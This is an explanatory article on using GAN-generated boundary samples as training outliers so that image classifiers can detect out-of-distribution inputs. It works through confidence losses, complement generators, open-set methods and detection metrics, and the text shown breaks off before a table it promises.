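# GAN-generated boundary samples as training outliers for classifiers, and why the joint training can fail to converge

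## Unfamiliar inputs, training outliers and generative adversarial networks

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of K known classes, such as the ten digits. It does this even when the input belongs to none of them, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a cat still outputs a digit, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging such inputs. One approach is to train the classifier with examples of inputs it should reject. Since 2016 researchers have made these examples with generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks in which one produces samples and the other tries to distinguish them from real data. In the best-known version, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier and a GAN together under a single "joint confidence loss" (*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution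 Samples*). They claimed that this training always converges, but it can fail to converge.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, $p_{in}$. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution. A training outlier is any sample, real or generated, that the classifier sees during training as an example of what to reject, and a boundary sample is a training outlier from the sparse region at the edge of the ID data. The vocabulary varies between fields. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found four or five research communities working on nearly the same problem under different names and with different test protocols.

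### Confidence on noise

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its softmax probabilities. Because these sum to one for every input, the classifier can express "none of these" only by spreading them evenly, at 1/K each for K classes. An even spread is rare because softmax exponentiates the logits. With ten classes, nine of which have equal logits, the tenth has a probability of 45% if its logit leads by 2, 91% if it leads by 4.5, and 99.9% if it leads by 9.

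Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They trained and tested a small network, with three fully connected layers of 256 units, on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It misread only 1.69% of the test digits, but its average confidence was 91% on images of Gaussian noise, 92% on printed characters from another dataset, and 83% on uniform noise.

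The 91% figure has long been used as an illustration, but it comes from one network and one kind of noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a different network on the same digits and found an average confidence of only 46% on blurred noise. Small, deliberately chosen changes to those noise images then raised the average to 100%.

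Hein and colleagues also proved that some overconfidence is unavoidable in ReLU networks, a very common kind built from units that output max(0, t). A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is scaled up by a factor α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits grow linearly with α, each at its own rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing one increases without limit and its softmax probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same slope in the region.

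Strictly, the theorem does not apply to images, because bounded pixel values limit how far an image can be scaled. In practice, a little scaling is often enough to produce high confidence. For the MNIST network, Hein and colleagues had to multiply uniform noise by a median factor of 1.5 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

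### A threshold as a detector

High confidence on noise would do no harm if confidence on real digits were reliably higher still. That is the idea behind the simplest detector. Compute a score q(x), here the classifier's confidence, and compare it with a threshold δ:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (ID)} & \text{if } q(x) \ge \delta \\ 0 \text{ (OOD)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this works better than one would expect from the 91%. Their network is more confident on a random test digit than on a random Gaussian noise image about 90% of the time. ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), refines the score by rescaling the logits and slightly perturbing the input before the comparison.

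Both methods use a trained classifier without changing it. If the classifier gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar confidence, no threshold separates them well. Lee and colleagues gave this as their reason for changing the training instead.

### Training on outliers

Training a classifier only on ID data does not constrain its outputs on other inputs. Training outliers add that constraint. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) explains that artificial outliers are attractive because adding them to the dataset turns detection into an ordinary two-class classification problem, which any classifier can learn. The designer also controls how many outliers there are. Steinbuss and Böhm point out that this number is a hidden assumption about how common outliers are, and that many inventors of such methods never discuss it.

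There are two usual ways to tell a K-class network what to do with a training outlier. One adds a reject class, a (K+1)th output. The other keeps the K classes and penalises any prediction on an outlier that departs from the uniform distribution U, which gives each class 1/K. The usual measure of that departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(U \,\|\, P) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{P_k}$$

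Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. With natural logarithms, the divergence penalty is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.91) + 0.9 × log(0.1/0.01) = −0.22 + 2.07, or about 1.85. For a nearly flat prediction, with 0.19 on one class and 0.09 on each of the rest, it is 0.03, and for an exactly flat one it is 0. The penalty has no upper limit, because every class whose probability approaches zero adds a term that grows without bound. With 0.9991 on the top class and 0.0001 on each of the others, it is about 6. Lee and colleagues add the average of this penalty over the training outliers to the normal classification loss and call the sum the confidence loss.

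The simplest way to generate outliers is to draw points uniformly from a box that encloses all the data, and this is also the most common choice in the literature that Steinbuss and Böhm surveyed. However, most of the box is far from the data. A distant outlier is trivial to separate, so it does little to determine the edge of the ID region and may even move that edge outwards.

Lee and colleagues showed this on a two-dimensional toy problem with two classes, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They first scattered 100 training outliers over a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis. The classifier remained overconfident just outside the labelled data. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the classifier was confident only on the labelled data. It gave the two classes roughly equal probability everywhere else in the large square, including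 where there were no training outliers.

In two dimensions, one can simply draw more points, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The small square covers 16% of the large one, so about one uniform draw in six lands in it. With the same proportions in ten dimensions, the share falls to roughly one in 10,000. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, the share is smaller than one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, so uniform sampling would practically never produce a point near the data.

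An experiment by Hein and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and filled half of each training batch with noise images on which they penalised confidence. Average confidence on noise dropped from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value for ten classes. On photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, it dropped from 80% to 33%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, it stayed at 76%. Training on noise therefore lowered confidence on some unfamiliar images, but not on those closest to the training data.

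This is a fair argument for placing outliers near the data, but Steinbuss and Böhm note that concentrating them there assumes something about where future outliers will appear, and so gives up some generality. Finding the edge of a dataset in thousands of dimensions is also a practical problem. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) avoided that search by using a large collection of real images or texts as outliers, but this requires a second dataset, which the GAN approach does not.

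### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed the GAN to imitate data. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), and the distribution of its samples is $p_G$. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

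$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Updates to D raise this value by moving its output towards 1 on real data and towards 0 on generated samples. Updates to G lower it by moving the samples to where D's output is high. The algorithm alternates between one or more gradient steps on D and a single step on G. Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that D classifies them as generated almost with certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) then gives G very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives stronger gradients and has the same fixed point.

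For a fixed generator one can work out the best discriminator exactly. Write both averages as a single integral over x:

$$\int p_{in}(x) \log D(x) + p_G(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \; dx$$

An unrestricted D can take any value at each x, so each point is a separate problem of the form a log y + b log(1 − y). Setting the derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) to zero gives y = a/(a + b), and hence

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

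The optimal output is 0.75 where real data are three times as dense as generated samples, and 0 where only generated samples occur. The same formula also applies to the older practice of training against uniform noise. With a constant in place of $p_G$, D* increases with $p_{in}$, so the classifier in effect estimates the density of the data.

Substituting the optimal discriminator D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{in}$ and $p_G$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal generator therefore has $p_G = p_{in}$. D* is then 1/2 everywhere, the objective equals −log 4 (about −1.39), and the game is at an equilibrium, where neither network can improve its own loss by changing alone. The generator then produces only in-distribution samples, which is a problem if it is meant to supply outliers.

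The derivation lets G and D be any functions. Real networks have limited capacity, meaning that their size and architecture restrict the functions they can represent, and training adjusts their parameters rather than the distributions themselves. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that the ideal equilibrium belongs to the unrestricted game and that the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold with neural networks. Salehi and colleagues write that the known weaknesses of GANs include unstable training and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample.

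### Scoring a detector

Suppose that a detector has processed 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs, with these confidences:

| Confidence | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random ID input. It does not depend on the choice of threshold. The OOD input has the lower confidence in 356 of the 20 × 20 = 400 pairs here, so the AUROC is 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

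The other common metrics use a single fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs and wrongly accepts 4 of the 20 OOD inputs. If ID is the positive group, the true positive rate (TPR) is 95% and the false positive rate, called FPR95 at this TPR, is 20%. The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects at the same threshold, which is 80%. FPR95 and this TNR always add up to 100%.

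Other papers count OOD as positive, which changes what FPR95 measures. In the example, the threshold has to be raised to 0.90 for the detector to flag 95% of the OOD inputs. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, which is 6 of 20, or 30%. The AUROC stays at 89% because swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers count ID as positive, others count OOD as positive, and some don't state which they use. The ODIN paper, Lee and colleagues and the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) all count ID as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, adopts OpenOOD's metrics but counts OOD as positive, and defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified.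 Taken literally, that would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every detector, so the reported figure is presumably the share of OOD inputs accepted, as in OpenOOD.

A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at the chosen threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, and obtained an AUROC of 90%. At the threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers.

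## The first generated outliers and the case for an imperfect generator, 2016 to 2018

Researchers first treated generated samples as a separate class in semi-supervised learning, where a dataset has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) tried to improve a K-class classifier with the unlabelled images. They added an output, K+1, for generated images, so that one network acts as both classifier and discriminator.

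### One network as classifier and discriminator

This network's estimate that an image is real is D(x) = 1 − P(K+1 | x). Its loss has three parts:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\log P(y \mid x, y \le K)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first part is ordinary classification on the labelled images, and the other two are the discriminator's side of the GAN game. An unlabelled image is known only to belong to one of the K classes.

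Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so Salimans and colleagues could fix the extra logit at 0. D then depends on the K ordinary logits alone:

$$D(x) = \frac{Z(x)}{Z(x) + 1}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

In a ten-class network, D is 6% for an image with all ten logits at −5. Raising one of them to 3 increases D to 95%. Training on generated images lowers D for those images, so it pushes all K logits down.

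The unlabelled images help only if real and generated images are hard to tell apart, so the generator has to approximate the data. Salimans and colleagues tried two ways of training it. Feature matching trains the generator to reproduce the average activations h(x) that real images produce in a hidden layer of the discriminator. Minibatch discrimination gives the discriminator a measure of how similar the images in a batch are, which helps it detect mode collapse.

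With feature matching and 100 labelled digits, the classifier mislabelled an average of 93 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, although the generated digits were easy to distinguish from real ones. Minibatch discrimination produced far more realistic digits, which human annotators told apart from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. But Salimans and colleagues reported that it "does not work at all" for training a classifier, and they did not explain why.

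### Why a perfect generator might add nothing

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed an explanation in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*. Suppose that the generator is perfect, so that $p_G = p_{in}$, and that the network has unlimited capacity. Take any classifier that fits the labelled images optimally, with class probabilities $q_k(x)$, and replace its logits with $\log q_k(x)$. The class probabilities stay the same, but Z is now 1 for every image, so D is 1/2 everywhere, which is optimal against a perfect generator. The altered network therefore minimises the whole loss.

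This works for every classifier that is optimal on the labelled images, including one that misclassifies most of the unlabelled images. The extra terms in the loss do not rule out such a classifier, and the optimisation algorithm determines which solution training reaches.

### The complement generator

Dai and colleagues then defined the generator they would prefer. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, $f_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x)$, so every image is a point in the space of features. For each class k, let $F_k$ be the region where the density of that class exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_k$. These regions must have gaps between them, and each must contain a labelled example. Let B be a convex set that encloses them all. A complement generator produces samples throughout the rest of B:

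$$F_G = B \setminus \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

Dai and colleagues proved that a network trained against such a generator classifies every point in every $F_k$ correctly, under four conditions:

- On each labelled image, the correct class has the highest logit.
- On each generated sample, all K logits are negative.
- On each unlabelled image, at least one of the K logits is positive.
- The generated samples are so numerous that every point of $F_G$ has one arbitrarily close to it.

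The proof works by contradiction. For example, suppose an unlabelled cat has its highest logit, 1, on the class "dog", and a labelled dog has a dog logit of 3. Logits are linear in the features, so the dog logit rises from 1 to 3 along the straight line between the two points. But that line crosses a gap between the cat and dog regions, where the generated samples keep every logit at or below zero. The network therefore cannot classify the cat as a dog, and the class boundary has to lie in the gap.

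The condition on unlabelled images is stricter than what the loss enforces. If all ten logits are −1, D is 79%, so the network treats the image as real even though no logit is positive. Dai and colleagues therefore added a conditional entropy term to the loss, which encourages the network to concentrate its prediction on one class.

Their appendix also proves that the set of feature vectors with all K logits negative is convex. The generated class can therefore lie between the known classes in feature space, but it cannot surround any of them. In a toy problem with two classes and two features, most of the generated samples lay between the classes. This convexity limits the rejection of unfamiliar inputs, because an input can be far from the known classes without being between them.

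### A generator loss with a density threshold

Feature matching is only a rough approximation of a complement generator. Dai and colleagues found that it places some samples inside the dense regions, where the network then mistakes real images for generated ones. It can also match the average with a few repeated images, which leaves gaps uncovered. Their generator loss keeps feature matching and adds a term against each fault:

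$$\min_G \; -\mathcal{H}(p_G) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\big[\log \hat p(x)\, \mathbb{1}[\hat p(x) > \epsilon]\big] + \big\| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G} h(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\, h(x) \big\|^2$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p_G)$ is high when the samples are varied. A GAN provides samples without their densities, so Dai and colleagues could not compute its entropy directly and tried two substitutes. The first uses an additional network, trained to recover the noise z from each generated image, to bound the entropy. The second, the pull-away term, is the average squared cosine similarity between the features of different samples in a batch. Reducing it makes the samples less alike.

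The middle term penalises samples in dense regions. The density estimate $\hat p$ comes from PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes the probability of an image. Dai and colleagues trained it on the training images, then froze it. They set the threshold ε at the 10th percentile of the real images' log-probabilities, so a generated sample is penalised only if it is more probable than the least probable tenth of the real images.

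Feature matching keeps the samples close to the data, so it serves in place of the set B. The other two terms equal the KL divergence between $p_G$ and a target distribution, up to a remainder that gives no useful gradient. The target is proportional to $1/\hat p$ where the density exceeds ε and constant elsewhere. The proof is about density in feature space, but the penalty uses density in pixel space because feature space keeps changing during training.

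The generator and the classifier train in alternation. On three benchmarks, including the house-number photographs of SVHN, Dai and colleagues improved on feature matching:

| Dataset and number of labels | Feature matching, as Salimans and colleagues reported it | Feature matching, as Dai and colleagues reran it | Best model of Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 93 errors | 85.0 errors | 79.5 errors |
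| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.11% | 6.83% | 4.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.63% | 16.14% | 14.41% |

The rerun used the old generator loss with added input noise and a different form of dropout. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these changes account for more than half of the total improvement.

The density threshold accounts for even less of the improvement. Neither the best CIFAR-10 model nor the SVHN model in the table used it, and adding it on SVHN lowered the error only from 4.25% to 4.19%. It had nothing to penalise there, since even the most probable generated image had a log-probability of −5,809, below the threshold of −5,622. On MNIST, where generated digits are realistic, the term reduced the errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the standard deviations were 11.7 and 9.8. The benefit on SVHN and CIFAR-10 came mostly from making the samples more varied, which supports covering the gaps much more than it supports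 the density threshold.

### Bad, or merely imperfect?

Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, accepted that a complement generator helps in practice but disputed the argument that good classification requires a bad generator. They showed that the logits can be adjusted to make D optimal against any fixed generator. Multiplying each $q_k(x)$ by $p_{in}(x)/p_G(x)$ before taking the logarithm makes D equal to the optimal $p_{in}/(p_{in} + p_G)$ without changing the class probabilities. So if a perfect generator adds nothing in this idealised setting, neither does any other. Any benefit from a complement generator must therefore come from the additional conditions, above all that the classes already occupy separate regions of feature space.

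Liu and Xiang also considered the complement assumption "too strong". Real images occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space, so a generator would need enormous capacity to fill the rest. The cat-and-dog argument requires only one generated sample on the line between the cat and some labelled dog. This condition is much weaker, but it must hold for every real image and every wrong class, and they left checking whether it does to future work.

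Liu and Xiang replaced the complement generator with an imperfect one. In their analysis, the best generator matches the data exactly only if the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class, which never quite happens in practice. They minimised the resulting formula for a one-dimensional Gaussian. As that probability fell further below 1, the generated distribution moved further from the data, but the two still largely overlapped. Such a generator may be good enough for semi-supervised learning, but it would be a poor source of training outliers.

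The experimental evidence for bad generators is also mixed. *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the method of Dai and colleagues with Triple GAN, using the same generator and classifier architectures for both methods. Triple GAN has a separate classifier and discriminator. It generates realistic images of a requested class, and the classifier trains on them as extra labelled data.

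With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the good generator led to 81.1% accuracy and the bad one to 77.6%. With 4,000 or 8,000 labels, the bad generator was ahead by at most 0.1 percentage points, no more than the variation between runs. On MNIST with 20 labels, the good generator led to 96% accuracy and the bad one to 68%, but the 96% depended on hand-picked labelled examples. With random ones, the good generator averaged 77%.

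Li and colleagues also found that the bad generator was sensitive to batch size. On SVHN, accuracy was 93.4% with batches of 20 images, 95.6% with 100 and 94.2% with 400. They suggested that small batches let the samples stray too far from the data, while large ones let the generator collapse and leave gaps uncovered. Bad generators still remained in use. *ScarceGAN* (2025), for example, trains one to help identify rare classes.

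All these experiments measured accuracy on the K known classes. The extra class was an aid during training, and no test included inputs from outside the dataset.

### Searching for boundary samples one at a time

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label the known classes correctly and also recognise examples of classes absent from training. Between 2017 and 2018, three groups generated training outliers for this task and trained the classifier to reject them outright instead of using a confidence loss. All three methods finish generating the samples before the final classifier trains on them, so that classifier minimises a single loss on a fixed dataset without competing against a generator.

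Yu, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Open-Category Classification by Adversarial Sample Generation*, borrowed the adversarial idea but used no generator network. Their method, ASG, searches for each sample separately. For a class k with real examples $R_k$ and already generated outliers $N_k$, it looks for the point x that minimises

$$P(x) + \lambda_1 \max\{0,\, d(x, R_k) - C_1\} + \lambda_2 \max\{0,\, C_2 - d(x, N_k)\}$$

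Here d is the distance to the nearest member of a set. P(x) is the probability that x belongs to class k, according to a discriminator trained with x among the negative examples. A low value means x is separable from the class. The second term penalises x for being further than $C_1$ from the nearest real example, and the third for being closer than $C_2$ to an earlier outlier. Together these two terms spread the samples around the edge of the class. Yu and colleagues set both $C_1$ and $C_2$ to the smallest distance between any two training examples of that class.

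The discriminator is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that predates deep networks. Since the objective has no convenient gradient, ASG uses an optimiser that only compares the objective's values at trial points. It generates 200 outliers per class, then trains one classifier per class to separate real examples from outliers. An input that every classifier rejects counts as novel.

Yu and colleagues noted that a discriminator with too much capacity can separate any generated point from the data, however close, while one with too little misses the shape of the class. They tuned the capacity on the known classes before generating any samples.

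Yu and colleagues reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On MNIST, with the digits 2, 3 and 5 as known classes and 100 examples of each, ASG scored 0.570 on known digits and 0.933 on unknown ones. The best competitors scored 0.552 and 0.918, with standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.03. The evidence is stronger on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages on twenty topics. ASG was significantly better than the runner-up, an ordinary SVM with a threshold, in 16 of 20 random selections of that data, and worse in one. ASG also generates extra examples of the known classes, which they credited for its larger advantage on small datasets. The scores combine the effect of these examples with that of the outliers.

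### Mixing known classes

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced G-OpenMax, which uses a GAN to extend OpenMax. OpenMax measures how far an input's last-layer activations are from the average for each known class. It fits a statistical distribution to the largest such distances in the training data and uses that distribution to shift probability from the known classes to an "unknown" class.

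G-OpenMax first trains an ordinary K-class classifier and a conditional GAN, whose generator receives noise and a class vector with a 1 for the desired class and 0 elsewhere. It then gives the trained generator mixed vectors whose entries sum to 1, such as 0.6 for the digit 3 and 0.4 for the digit 8. If the classifier's prediction for the resulting image differs from the class with the largest weight, the image goes into a reject class as an outlier. Finally, G-OpenMax trains a second classifier on the K original classes plus the reject class and applies the OpenMax adjustment to its outputs.

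The selection rule is loose because it would count a perfect 8 as unknown if the largest weight in the mixture was on 3. Salehi and colleagues describe a stricter version where the classifier must predict none of the mixed classes.

Ge and colleagues tested the method with six known and four unknown digits from MNIST, and with 60 known and 35 unknown classes from HASYv2, a set of handwritten symbols. At the best thresholds, its accuracy at recognising unknown classes was almost 10 percentage points higher than OpenMax's. A plain softmax classifier also improved when trained on the generated images, so the benefit did not depend on the OpenMax adjustment.

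Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement on photographs from ImageNet. Mixing classes produced either unrealistic objects or images that looked like a single class. They had assumed that unknown classes share features with the known ones, as handwritten characters do with one another, and they excluded inputs from other datasets. Their generator, trained only on the digits 2 to 7, even produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. Success on the remaining digits therefore does not show that the method would reject unrelated inputs, such as a photograph of a cat.

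### Altering real images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, started from real images instead of class mixtures. They trained an encoder E that maps an image to a point z and a generator G that maps z back to an image. The loss combined reconstruction error with a GAN loss. Separately, they trained a K-class classifier with logits $f_k$. With all of these networks finished, they took a training image x, encoded it, and moved the point by gradient descent to minimise

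$$\|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(G(z))}\Big)$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original image. The second lowers the logits of all known classes, and it equals −log P(K+1) if the reject class has a fixed logit of 0, as in Salimans and colleagues' work. After a fixed number of steps, the generator decodes the point into a "counterfactual" image, which resembles the original but which the classifier no longer confidently assigns to any class.

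Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images, labelled them K+1, and trained a new classifier from the old one's weights. Their detector scores an input by the probability of the reject class minus the highest probability of any known class. They tested it with six known and four unknown classes per dataset, and on Tiny ImageNet with 20 known classes out of 200. The AUROC values are averages over five random splits of the classes:

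| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 97.8% | 88.6% | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| OpenMax | 98.1% | 89.4% | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| G-OpenMax variant | 98.4% | 89.6% | 67.5% | 58.0% |
| Counterfactual images | 98.8% | 91.0% | 69.9% | 58.6% |

Accuracy on the known classes did not fall, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 80.1% to 82.1%. But the AUROC gain over OpenMax on CIFAR-10 was only 0.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 4 points across the splits. The comparison with G-OpenMax is indirect, because Neal and colleagues rebuilt that method with their own encoder and generator and a different selection rule. Every method in the table was far less accurate on natural photographs than on digits, and none was much better than chance on Tiny ImageNet.

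## The joint confidence loss of 2017 and its experiments

The open-set methods of 2017 and 2018 generated all their outliers before training the final classifier. Lee and colleagues instead trained the generator and classifier together, with the classifier learning from the generator's samples and the generator learning from the classifier's predictions. Their paper appeared as a preprint in November 2017 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018.

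### What the confidence loss does to a classifier

The confidence loss adds a penalty on training outliers to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{out}}[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, $p_{out}$ for the distribution of the training outliers, and β for the weight of the penalty.

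If the classifier has unlimited capacity, one can work out its best prediction at each point. Write $q_k(x)$ for the true probability of class k at x. Apart from constants, the point x contributes

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[p_{in}(x)\, q_k(x) + \frac{\beta\, p_{out}(x)}{K}\Big] \log P_k(x)$$

to the loss. The probabilities that minimise such a sum are proportional to the brackets, so

$$P_k^*(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\, q_k(x) + \beta\, p_{out}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + \beta\, p_{out}(x)}$$

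The prediction that minimizes the confidence loss is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. With ten classes, β = 1 and an unambiguous label, the confidence is 0.91 where in-distribution data are nine times as dense as outliers, 0.55 where the two are equally dense, and 0.10 where there are only outliers.

Averaging with the uniform distribution never changes which class has the highest probability, so in this ideal case the penalty does not reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues thought it might reduce accuracy in a real network, but found that it did not, and attributed this to the expressive power of deep networks.

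The formula does not determine the classifier's predictions where both densities are zero, as they are almost everywhere in image space. Predictions there depend on how the network extrapolates, so the position of the outliers matters. In Lee and colleagues' toy problem, drawing the 100 outliers from the smaller square put about six times as many near the data, and the classifier's predictions became uncertain even far outside that square.

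This led Lee and colleagues to the intuition that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". In a ReLU network that effect is limited, because Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that confidence eventually rises again in almost every direction.

### Real outliers that did not help

Before generating any outliers, Lee and colleagues tested the confidence loss with real images. Their main classifier was VGG-13, a network with ten convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained one copy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and another with the two datasets swapped.

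The detector was a plain threshold on confidence. As unseen OOD inputs they used Gaussian noise, 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, and 10,000 photographs of rooms and other scenes from a dataset called LSUN, all at 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the true negative rate (TNR), the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of the ID inputs:

| ID data | OOD inputs in the test | Ordinary training | Confidence loss with real outliers |
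|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (seen in training) | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (seen in training) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.5% |

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. The published version has 9.9% instead of 10.1% for Tiny ImageNet, which makes the fall slightly larger.

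The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject SVHN house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. Lee and colleagues suggested that the SVHN images do not cover the other test sets. The failure was not specific to one network or detector. The TNR on LSUN fell from 10.7% to 8.1% with AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and from 20.8% to 12.2% when they applied ODIN to VGG-13.

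They also trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian noise and SVHN images together as outliers. The VGG-13 detector then rejected all of the noise, as expected after training on it. Its TNR rose from 13.6% to 15.9% on Tiny ImageNet and from 14.0% to 17.3% on LSUN. Adding a second kind of outlier thus turned a small loss into a small gain, although neither kind resembles the test photographs.

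In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a smaller network on SVHN with several sets of outliers and compared how well it then detected CIFAR-10 images. Photographs from Tiny ImageNet or LSUN helped more than Gaussian noise, which they took as support for placing outliers close to the in-distribution data. But the photographs are also closer than the noise to the CIFAR-10 images, so the experiment does not show which kind of closeness helped.

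### A generator for boundary samples

One cannot choose real outliers to match the test inputs if those inputs are unknown. Lee and colleagues therefore designed a generator whose samples should lie close to the ID data but outside its dense regions. Its loss adds one term to the ordinary GAN game. For now, the classifier is fixed:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

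The KL term is the confidence-loss penalty computed on generated samples instead of real outliers. But here it trains the generator, which can lower the term only by moving its samples to where the classifier's predictions are closer to uniform.

Lee and colleagues interpreted this as a move towards low density. They approximated the density $p_{in}(x)$ by the exponential of the KL divergence. For ten classes, this exponential is 1 when the prediction is flat, about 6.4 at a confidence of 0.91 and about 400 at 0.9991. The approximation avoids the need for a separate density model such as PixelCNN++, which Dai and colleagues needed for their complement generator and which can take a lot of computation to train.

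How good the approximation is depends on the classifier. After ordinary training, a classifier is often confident far from the data, where the true density is zero, so the KL term keeps samples out of that empty region. A classifier can also be unsure in a dense region where two classes overlap, and there the KL term draws samples into the data.

The other two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which keeps the samples close to the data. Each generated sample adds log(1 − D(x)) plus β times its KL divergence to the generator's loss. The following table works this out for three hypothetical samples, with made-up discriminator outputs:

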